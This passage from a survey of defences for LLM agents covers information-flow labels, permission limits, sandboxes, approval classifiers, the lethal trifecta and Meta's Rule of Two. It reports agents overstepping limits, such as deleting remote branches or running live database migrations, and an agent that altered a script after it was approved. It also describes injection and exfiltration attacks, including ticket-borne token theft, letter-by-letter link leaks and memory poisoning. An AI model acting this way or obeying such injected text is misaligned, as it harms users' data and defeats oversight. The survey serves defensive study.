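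They also argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to information-flow control. Such systems complete up to 30% fewer tasks than an agent that may do anything without asking, but many real products already ask a person to approve consequential actions. Labels can show which of those actions are safe without approval. In their tests, even a basic system reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. This defense is reasonable for products that would otherwise ask about everything, but it does not help an agent that has to work overnight with nobody to ask.

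### One mechanism for trust and data

Supporters of information-flow control make the stronger claim that one mechanism can enforce both the trust boundary and the data boundary. The integrity label on a tool call records whether any untrusted source could have influenced it. A policy that blocks consequential actions with an untrusted label would therefore stop an injected instruction from causing such an action, even if the model tried to follow it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* makes this case with two policies. One stops prompt injection by preventing untrusted data from influencing consequential actions, and the other stops exfiltration by limiting data to permitted destinations.

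The GitHub attack, in which a stranger's issue gets an assistant to publish private code, shows how the labels work together. The issue is public and untrusted, and the code is private. Once the agent has read both, the monitor stops it from posting in public. This removes one part of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The monitor does not interrupt an agent that works only on public projects or only on private ones.

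Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the claim some independent support in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*. They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing the rules that actions must come from the user's instructions and that data may go only where it should, but not as protecting the model's judgment from slanted text.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are no longer a good way to test the claim. When Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova ran the Slack attacks on their four newer models, all 105 failed even without policies. They therefore simulated a model with no resistance by modifying ELBA, a system in which agents write Haskell programs and a library checks the labels. In the modified version, a subagent that encountered an injection received only the attacker's text as its task.

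ELBA resisted all 735 attacks with each model when policies were on, compared with between 425 and 621 when they were off. The policies also reduced the number of tasks that ELBA completed under attack, from 494–558 to 294–351 out of 735.

This is an advantage over training and screening, because repeated attempts do not help an attacker get past a rule that ordinary code enforces correctly. Garby and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, and checked the proofs by computer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker writes every untrusted input, provided developers label sources correctly, put checks on every sensitive tool and give the agent no way to override a label.

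Integrity labels enforce the trust boundary but do not replace it, because somebody still has to decide which sources are trusted. The labels are also too coarse for some trust rules. The office assistant's rule lets it use facts from a stranger's email but not obey instructions in it. A label cannot distinguish between the two, because it records only that the email may have influenced an action. If the user asks the assistant to pay the amount on an invoice, a strict policy blocks the payment even if the invoice is legitimate.

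### Leaks without an injection

Integrity labels are less useful when the attacker asks for information in a way that looks like ordinary work. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied agents that hold one person's private records and deal with other people. In one scenario, an agent holds a man's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife wants it. The best existing defenses were prompts telling the model to check who was asking and to get consent. Shim and colleagues got around these checks with requests that did not look like requests for information.

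They also built a defense called FlowSeal, which moves the decision to release data out of the agent's model. They tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, running each of 105 scenarios three times. The table gives the share of sensitive items that leaked under FlowSeal and under a detailed consent-checking prompt from earlier research.

| Attack | How the diagnosis gets out | Leaked with the prompt | Leaked with FlowSeal |
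|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative workspace lure | The agent fills in its part of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Semantic obfuscation | The agent deletes false records from a list, leaving the true ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Channel decoupling | An email asks only for the reply "completed", while a shared page asks for the details | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal labels each private record with its owner. Code intercepts every tool call, tracks which records the agent has read, and classifies each destination as trusted, untrusted or unknown. It lets the agent write to trusted destinations and blocks writes to untrusted ones. For an unknown destination, it sends the relevant records and the proposed text to a separate model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". The agent cannot skip this check by misunderstanding the conversation, because the code runs it every time.

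FlowSeal still depends on a separate model for the hardest decision, although that model does not have access to the conversation. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked everything to unknown recipients, leakage in the shared-page attack was only 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. When they let everything through, the agent completed 79.4% of those tasks, but leakage was 24.9%. With the separate model, it completed 72.4%, close to the 75.9% it completed with the best prompt defense.

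The formal guarantee therefore holds only if that model makes no mistakes. An attacker who can influence the proposed text may also be able to mislead the model that checks it.

In Costa and colleagues' design for FIDES, code checks every call. Shim and colleagues, who did not test FIDES, say instead that it leaves enforcement to the model. Still, the attack that gets an agent to delete false records shows why indirect leaks matter. The agent never writes down the secret, but the attacker learns it from the agent's choices. FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover this kind of leak.

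### Spreading labels, exceptions and policies

FlowSeal does nothing useful without its separate model, which is an extreme case of label spread. Labels can only become stricter as an agent combines data, so an agent that has read enough may no longer be allowed to write to anyone.

Microsoft gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to reply to unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them, has also written. Only Alex and the sender may read each email. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it cannot leak the figures to Marco by accident. But the same restriction would also block a reply to Marco about lunch.

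Storing data in variables slows this spread. Developers can also try to work out which messages influenced the model's answer and ignore the labels on the rest, but then the guarantee depends on that analysis being right.

Every practical system therefore needs exceptions. Declassification makes a confidentiality label less strict, for example when a company publishes its sales figures. Endorsement, the equivalent for integrity, marks untrusted data as trusted. To prevent attackers from triggering exceptions, FIDES can use a rule called robust declassification, which allows data to go to new readers only if the decision comes from a trusted context. The rule does not protect against the user's own mistakes. If the user mistakenly asks the agent to send the salary file to the supplier, the context is trusted, so a policy with this exception would allow it. To prevent this, developers have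 to require that the recipient always be permitted to read the data, or have the system ask the user to confirm.

Endorsement can save users a lot of work. Kolluri and colleagues describe an untrusted email containing a to-do list of ten items. The user can approve ten separate actions, or endorse the email once and let the agent do the rest. But if the email also hides an eleventh item and the user overlooks it, endorsing the email approves that item too. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because whether to share private data depends too much on the situation. Prudentia prompts the user about each call instead.

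Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, could endorse data by itself. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. In both, the user had asked Randori to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. When Randori could not endorse data, it resisted this attack but also could not complete the same task when the file had not been replaced.

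A system can also make too few exceptions. When the data's owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal released only 32.7% of the records it should have, while the prompt defenses released 61.0% to 85.6%. This was mostly because FlowSeal's agent asked for consent less often.

Somebody also has to write the policies. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL's policies are Python functions that approve or deny one tool call at a time. CaMeL's creators list writing and maintaining them among its main limitations, and warn that users asked to approve too many actions may stop paying attention. Tool permission systems need similar rules, but information-flow control also needs a label for every source and a way to calculate the label of every result. To add a server to Microsoft's labeling software, a developer has to describe the format of each tool's output, write a function that passes labels from the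 tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for it.

Early products reduce this work with simple defaults. Microsoft (2026) released FIDES in May as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support, though it does not yet cover all tools. GitHub's server labels everything from public projects as public and untrusted, and everything from private projects as private and trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's bug report into a private project, the server therefore labels the stranger's text as trusted. For email, FIDES's creators treated the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, but acknowledge that someone may have shared the message more widely.

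## The case for limiting what the agent may do

The main argument for relying on limits to an agent's actions is that they work the same way whatever led the model to propose an action. For example, if the office assistant mistakes signed contracts for old drafts, labels on data do not help, and preventing it from deleting the contracts takes a limit on what it may do.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a coding agent might do something dangerous because it is too eager to help, misjudges how far an action reaches, follows an injected instruction or pursues a goal of its own. In all four cases, the defense is to block the action. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and one that tried to run migrations on a live database. Both agents were overeager and neither was under attack, so even a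 perfect trust rule would not have helped. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) adds the case of a model with a hidden backdoor in its weights. Nobody has a reliable way to find such backdoors, but a check on tool calls applies to the resulting call as it would to any other.

Telling a model to be careful is not a reliable substitute for limiting what it may do. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three models a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and they still allowed 78.1% of dangerous operations. The figure counts requests for approval as permission, even though the prompt called for them, because Jing assumed that an agent working alone would approve its own request. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence. Across five runs of the same case, with the randomness setting at zero, their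 answers matched only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, whereas ordinary code gives the same answer every time.

### Three sets of permissions

An action should run only if the user may take it, the agent may take it and the task needs it. If U, A and T are the sets of tool calls that pass each of these conditions, then:

permitted = U ∩ A ∩ T

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to delete last month's drafts and email a list of them to the user's manager. The assistant may delete files only in the scratch folder, which several colleagues share.

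| Proposed call | User may (U) | Agent may (A) | Task needs (T) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's draft in the scratch folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Delete a colleague's draft in the scratch folder | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Delete the user's draft in the contracts folder | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Email the list to the manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Email the list to a stranger | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |

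The user's permissions protect the colleague's draft only if the file server can identify which user the assistant is working for. If the assistant logs in with its own account, which can reach everybody's files, the server checks only the assistant's permissions and deletes the draft, making the assistant a confused deputy. The company can prevent this with a delegated credential, a token that gives the assistant only its current user's permissions. The token does not protect users' own contracts from the assistant, because the assistant can delete whatever its user can. The fixed limit on the agent does protect them, but it also leaves one draft where the user did not want it.

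Limits based on what the current task needs are the hardest to enforce, because those needs change with every request and usually nobody has written them down. But without such limits, the assistant is allowed to do anything its job could ever require, including emailing the list to a stranger.

### Choosing tools and checking arguments

The simplest limit is a tool allowlist, which names the tools an agent may call. The list can change during a task. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) hide each risky tool until the task requires it and a trusted source has confirmed some fact, such as the recipient. An injected order to send mail fails while the mail tool is hidden, provided the software also refuses calls to hidden tools. The protection collapsed when injected text could forge the confirmation.

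An allowlist is too coarse for the office assistant, which has to send mail. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between being able to call a tool and being entitled to make a particular call. A support agent may need to issue refunds, but that does not entitle it to refund any amount to any account. Checking the format of the arguments does not help, since an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

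Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has. None checks by default whether the values in each call are authorized, though developers can add such a check. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain ran a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. The same call failed under ScopeGate, a monitor that Mellafe Zuvic built. ScopeGate checks each call in this order:

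1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the account, must have approved values.
3. Any amount of money must be a real number within a ceiling.
4. Where the operator requires it, the call must carry a key that prevents the same action from running twice.

Anything that fails a step or causes an error is refused. An early version allowed a payment whose amount was "not a number" because the comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that saw the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the test, but ten is too few to show how often it would block harmless calls in practice.

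The operator's list cannot contain the task's needs, because the operator does not know what the user will ask for. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules for each request. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email:

1. The policy model sees only the request, and allows a search for that one email.
2. The list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack. The policy model proposes adding those tools. This expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
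3. The agent finds the right Slack recipient, and the policy model limits posts to that person. This only narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows sending mail, and adding one would be another expansion.

A solver for logical formulas, rather than the policy model, decides whether a change expands the permissions. It checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If not, the change waits for approval, so an attacker who fools the policy model still cannot widen the permissions unnoticed.

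On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. In this test, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the agent's permissions. The result therefore depended on the policy model writing sensible rules, not on the guarantee against unnoticed expansion. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the first policy was kept throughout, and never when a person reviewed every policy. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

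Mellafe Zuvic would reject this design because no part of a policy should come from a model's output, since whatever corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the policy. Progent partly addresses this objection by having the model write the first policy before it reads any untrusted content. Later updates are more exposed, so it matters who or what approves them. Progent also cannot stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires, such as a seller's text that tricks a shopping agent into preferring the seller's product.

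### Sandboxes and short-lived credentials

Rules on arguments work badly for coding agents, which run shell commands whose text may not reveal what they do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a routine command that deletes temporary build files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of the paper's two test projects it also deletes the source code. A sandbox is a restricted environment, typically enforced by the operating system, that limits what a command can do without having to interpret it. For example, it may let a program write to only one folder and block its access to the network.

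Jing measured how much protection a sandbox adds. The tests start after an agent has proposed an action, so the results don't depend on the agent's reasons for proposing it. In the design tested, a gate outside the model allows or blocks each action, a separate program runs the allowed ones, and an auditor checks the records. Jing tried to get 117 dangerous commands past various versions of this design by disguising them, for example by writing a file's path in an unusual way.

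| Protection | Dangerous commands that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The figures with a sandbox come from a model of the sandbox's behavior. In the real sandbox, five of 66 commands took effect. Of these, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and one deleted a file on another disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented. The harmless tasks were refused because the gate allowed writing to more folders than the sandbox did.

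Jing's tests also showed that, in an early version, an agent could get a script approved, change it and then run the changed script. Jing therefore tied each approval to the exact bytes of the file and made it valid for only one use.

Credentials can be just as narrow. Many agents hold a login that stays valid for a whole session, so one successful injection lets the attacker do anything the login allows. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces that login with signed tokens, a version of Hardy's capabilities. The model proposes a tool call with a stated purpose, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money is valid for one transfer within 30 seconds, and the agent must already hold permission to check the balance. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. An agent that delegates work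 to another can pass on its permission for the same action, but cannot extend the time limit or the number of calls.

Expiry dates and call limits reduce the damage, but an attacker's transfer can fit within them as easily as a legitimate one. AgentCap also checks where sensitive arguments came from. It rejects a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as the description of an earlier transaction. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the remaining attacks only changed what the agent told the user, and others used arguments or fields that the policy did not cover. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested AgentCap against attackers who adapt to it.

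### Dropping to the author's privileges

The check on the payment's recipient makes a permission depend on who supplied the information. David C of the NCSC recommends a much broader rule of this kind, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The office assistant could delete drafts while working only from its user's request. Once it opened a stranger's email, it could do only what the stranger could, so it could not access the user's files. An attacker would then gain nothing from an injection, even if the model obeyed it completely.

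This makes the privilege boundary depend on the trust boundary. The software has to track whose text the model has read and what each author may do, so if it misidentifies an author, it applies the wrong permissions.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, turn a closely related idea into a formal rule. If X is the set of people whose information influenced an action, and P(u) is the set of actions that person u may take, then:

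permitted(X) = the intersection of P(u) for every u in X

In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. The agent may do this only if Ava and Ben both have permission to update the record. FIDES would mark Ben's report as either trusted or untrusted, but Conflux uses the company's existing permissions, so the agent can use the report for some actions and not others.

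Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show why the model cannot apply such a rule by itself. Suppose an authorized colleague and an attacker write documents with the same text. A fixed rule that uses only the text and the user's request has to treat both documents alike, so it either allows the attacker's action or blocks the colleague's. The software therefore has to keep a separate record of who wrote each document.

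The rule provably keeps every action within the permissions of everyone who influenced it, provided the software checks every action, rechecks permissions just before each one runs, and records every influence correctly. The last condition is hard to meet. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document, the record has to name the attacker as well as Ava. A mail gateway that suppresses some messages also influences the agent, even though it writes nothing, so the record has to include it too.

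Reading more can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so the order of work matters. The office assistant should delete the drafts before it opens the stranger's email. If it needs information from the email to decide what to delete, no order will work. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many useful tasks the agent can still complete under the rule. Their AgentDojo tests involved only reading data, so they did not test the rule on actions. Their proof also does not cover messages, which make up much of an office assistant's work.

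### What tight limits cost

A limit that blocks an attacker's unexpected call may also block a call the user's task needs. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent kept the agent about as useful as before, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a clear loss when they ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without an attack, the agent completed about 81% of tasks unprotected, 78% with AgentCap and 68% with Progent. Progent's generated rules often allowed only the argument values the policy model had predicted, so the agent could not use legitimate values it found later.

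AgentCap had an advantage in this comparison because its creators wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and the benchmark's user tasks. They did not change the policies after seeing results, but a company cannot read its employees' requests in advance. Even with this advantage, AgentCap's losses grew to about 7 percentage points with GPT-5.4.

Sandboxes also need upkeep. Anthropic describes its own as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Users who find this tiresome can turn the protection off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. It also reports that nearly half of active command-line users had written standing rules for shell commands, and that most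 of those rules allowed almost any command.

### People as the gate

The software can ask a person about calls outside the rules instead of refusing them all. This is most useful for judging what the task requires, since users know what they meant by a request. For example, a user can let the agent delete a draft in the contracts folder but not the contract next to it.

Approval prompts protect users only to the extent that users pay attention to them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. This alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands.

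Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, but that does not easily explain why the refusal rate fell over a session.

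Uninformative prompts also weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and links 105 of them to user review. In 80, the actions had gone ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a sign of growing trust.

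Letting people set permissions in advance does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model, and a third wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group that wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. Case-by-case approval did better with only 18 prompts, though, and a developer may face hundreds in a day.

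### Automatic approval

Developers of coding agents are now moving this decision to another model. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans of Claude Code in August 2026. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, because such edits are easy to inspect and reverse. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the results of earlier calls or the agent's explanations. Text that a third party has placed in a tool result therefore cannot reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decision. If the classifier blocks an action,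 the agent has to find another way or ask the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier Anthropic described in March 2026 did less well in an earlier test on real cases. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far, though it blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. "Clean up the PR", for example, does not authorize overwriting a project's history. Like every other mechanism here, the classifier has difficulty establishing what the task needs.

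Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review. This result is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off.

A classifier that reads only the command cannot distinguish a harmless "make clean" from a destructive one. Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, therefore runs each command in a sandbox without a network connection and gives a second model a report of what the command did. If that model flags the command, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests where an innocent-looking command ran a destructive tool, Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of tasks. Six existing systems, including a version of Claude Code's auto mode with a different company's model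 as the classifier, each allowed harm in at least 35.3%. Caper blocked 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

Automatic approval weakens the original argument for the privilege boundary. A sandbox blocks a forbidden write however persuasive the request, but a classifier can be wrong, and one that shares the agent's blind spots may be wrong at the same time as the agent. Anthropic accepts that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, suggests running low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for riskier ones, and blocking some entirely. It also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo mistakes. A checkpoint could restore the assistant's deleted drafts, but it could not recall an email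 sent outside the company.

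## The case for removing one of three capabilities

Trust rules, flow controls and limits on actions each try to enforce one boundary. Another approach starts from the attack. To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs the agent to do several things in a row, so a developer can stop the theft by making any one of them impossible. This is the closest anyone comes to arguing that one boundary can replace another.

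### The lethal trifecta

The best-known version comes from the software developer who proposed the Dual LLM pattern. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users not to combine three capabilities in one agent:

1. Access to private data.
2. Exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control.
3. A way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data.

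The mail-forwarding attack needs all three capabilities, because the attacker's email has to reach the model, the agent has to search the inbox, and the results have to get out. Each capability corresponds roughly to a boundary. Keeping out all untrusted content is a strict trust rule, removing access to private data is a privilege rule about reading, and blocking communication acts as a data rule.

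None of these measures depends on the model detecting an attack. Willison contrasts them with products marketed as catching 95% of injections. That rate would be inadequate in web security because attackers look for the other 5%.

The theft fails if any one of the three capabilities is missing, but it may still fail when all three are present, because the model may ignore the injection. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) calls an agent with all three "unconditionally exploitable", which is too strong, given how rarely attacks on the best models now succeed.

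Users can easily assemble the trifecta by accident. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents, lets them combine tools from different companies, none of which controls the combination. A single tool can also provide all three capabilities. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack on the MCP server of Supabase, a database company. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a table of secret access tokens and add its contents to the ticket, where the attacker can read them. The data leaves through an ordinary database write, so connecting the assistant in read-only mode would block this route.

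### Which capability to remove

Willison usually recommends removing external communication, because the user tends to lose the least that way. Untrusted content is hard to keep out. For example, many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into tickets for their programmers, so a stranger's text can end up in what looks like an internal system.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ChatGPT users in June 2026, follows this approach. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but an injection can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at elevated risk rather than for everyone, since it makes ChatGPT less useful.

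It is hard to close every route by which data can leave. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web tool so that an injected instruction could not make it put private data in an address and visit it. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. Each choice among the 26 links gave the site's owner up to 4.7 bits of information. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

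Developers can also enforce this restriction when they grant permissions. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping*, a fixed filter checks each proposed set of permissions. If the set lets an agent read the company's database, the filter removes permission to send external email or make web requests. This rule is simple to enforce, but it also restricts agents that never encounter untrusted content, because it treats every agent as if it might.

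Anthropic hopes to let coding agents keep all three capabilities. After every injection attack on its models failed in the test of auto mode, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its report "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing. A few weeks later, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had tricked Claude Code into running an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic said the behavior was as designed.

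### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft, but an injected order to delete files can do harm without sending anything to the attacker. In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* extended the idea to such attacks. Its name comes from *The Rule Of 2*, a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Under that rule, code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

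Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must not work autonomously, and at a minimum needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

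Its main example is another mail-forwarding attack, in which a spam email targets Email-Bot, an assistant that also has to send replies. Each permitted pair breaks the attack at a different point:

| Properties kept | What the developer restricts | Where the attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The bot reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model |
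| A and C | The bot has no access to sensitive data or systems, for example because it runs in a test environment | The model may obey, but there is nothing valuable to send |
| A and B | The bot sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The model may collect the messages, but cannot send them to the attacker |

The three designs protect equally well against this attack but differ in usefulness. The bot with A and C has no real inbox to manage, and the bot with B and C ignores mail from new customers. Only the bot with A and B can still do most of its job, which fits Willison's preference for restricting communication.

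The A and B bot still sends mail, though. Meta treats property C as removed once the developer has limited it enough, so somebody has to judge how much is enough. Meta mentions that an injection could also make the bot send phishing messages to the user's friends. If those friends are on the list of trusted recipients, the list would stop the theft but not the phishing. A person who reads each draft carefully could stop both.

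A and B can also be hard to tell apart. A security blogger points out in notes on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), that spam and private mail arrive in the same inbox. A developer building the B and C bot needs software that separates the two before the model reads anything.

An agent may switch from one pair to another during a session if the order is safe. In Meta's example, the agent starts with A and C and researches on the internet without access to internal systems. It then gains access to those systems and permanently loses the ability to communicate. The context may already contain an injection, but the agent can no longer send anything out. The reverse order would be dangerous because private data would still be in the context when the agent gained access to the internet.

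Some tasks need all three capabilities. In a Hacker News discussion republished by the site frontpage, one user asked whether most people want an agent to have all three. Meta concedes that the rule works poorly for some popular uses, such as background work where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

### Harms that need fewer than three

If an attack needs every link in a chain, cutting one link stops it. This does not help with harms that need only some of the links:

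| Harm | Properties it needs |
|---|---|
| An injection makes the agent send private data to an attacker | A, B and C |
| The agent misunderstands its user and deletes a live database | B and C |
| The user asks the agent to email the salary file to a supplier by mistake | B and C |
| An injection makes the agent tell its user that nothing in the inbox is urgent | A |

Meta's example of an internal coding agent shows how much risk a compliant design can leave. The agent writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure. It can access and change some live production systems, so it has B and C. To remove A, the developers filter everything the agent reads by who wrote it. They also want the agent to work at scale with as little human intervention as possible.

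Suppose an engineer asks this agent to delete an unused test database, and it deletes a live one with a similar name. The agent has read only vetted text and acted on a legitimate request, so it has obeyed the Rule of Two. The rule even makes this design attractive, because an agent that never reads untrusted input does not need a person's approval. Limiting the agent's permissions to test databases would have prevented this.

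Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it, and lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not cover. The rule also excludes less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. By August 2026, Willison was also treating accidental damage as a separate problem from injection.

The coding agent also depends heavily on its filter. The blogger doubts that filtering code by author would work well, because most code changes aren't digitally signed. If the filter lets one malicious file through, the agent has all three properties and nobody is checking what it does.

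### Agents without private data

Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of capabilities "safe". Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule because it covered more than data theft. But Willison soon objected to the label, since an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even if it never sees private data. Willison added that an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple.

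Mick Ayzenberg, one of the rule's creators, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may change things and communicate freely only where this cannot seriously harm its user, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" but kept the three properties the same, and Ayzenberg described the rule as a minimum bar against the worst effects of injection.

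This answers the objection, but it makes B much broader. A developer who wants to remove B has to identify every system that matters and keep the agent away from all of them. That privilege boundary is hard to draw, and the rule does not help with drawing it. The agent could also still harm other people, as Meta acknowledges by listing spam among the threats outside the rule.

### Text that outlasts its session

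Meta counts properties within one session, but an agent's files and memory can outlast the session. Suppose an assistant reads a web page and saves notes about it in a session with no access to private data. That session has A and C. The next day, a new session reads the notes, opens the salary file and sends mail. It appears to have only B and C, but the notes may contain an instruction from the web page.

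A Hacker News user, jFriedensreich, argued that anything an agent changes after reading untrusted input should count as untrusted. The second session would then have all three properties and need supervision. To apply this principle, the software has to record where the notes came from, as the integrity labels in FIDES do. Willison pointed to CaMeL as a system that already tracks sources, and defended Meta's rule as a way to help people understand the problem.

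The blogger asked whether property C includes changes to the agent's own memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) includes writing to memory in its version of the third capability. Counting memory writes would not solve the problem by itself, because the first session is allowed to have both A and C. The solution depends on whether the second session treats the notes as untrusted.

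Stored text can carry an attack. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note contains an instruction to use "Harbor Clearing" in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default rule. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues measured how often such attacks work across 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. They gave an agent malicious text, ended the session and deleted the conversation, but kept the agent's memory, files and tool data. They then started a new session with a harmless request.

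On average across five models, the agent stored the malicious text in 77.4% of cases. It loaded the text again in 86.3% of those, and the text then worked as intended 64.6% of the time. Overall, 41.9% of attacks succeeded. Attacks that planted false facts succeeded much more often (73.6%) than attacks on the agent's actions (35.5%). These agents were not following Meta's rule, so the figures measure how easily text crosses from one session to another, not how often an agent that followed the rule would fail.

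### Teams of agents

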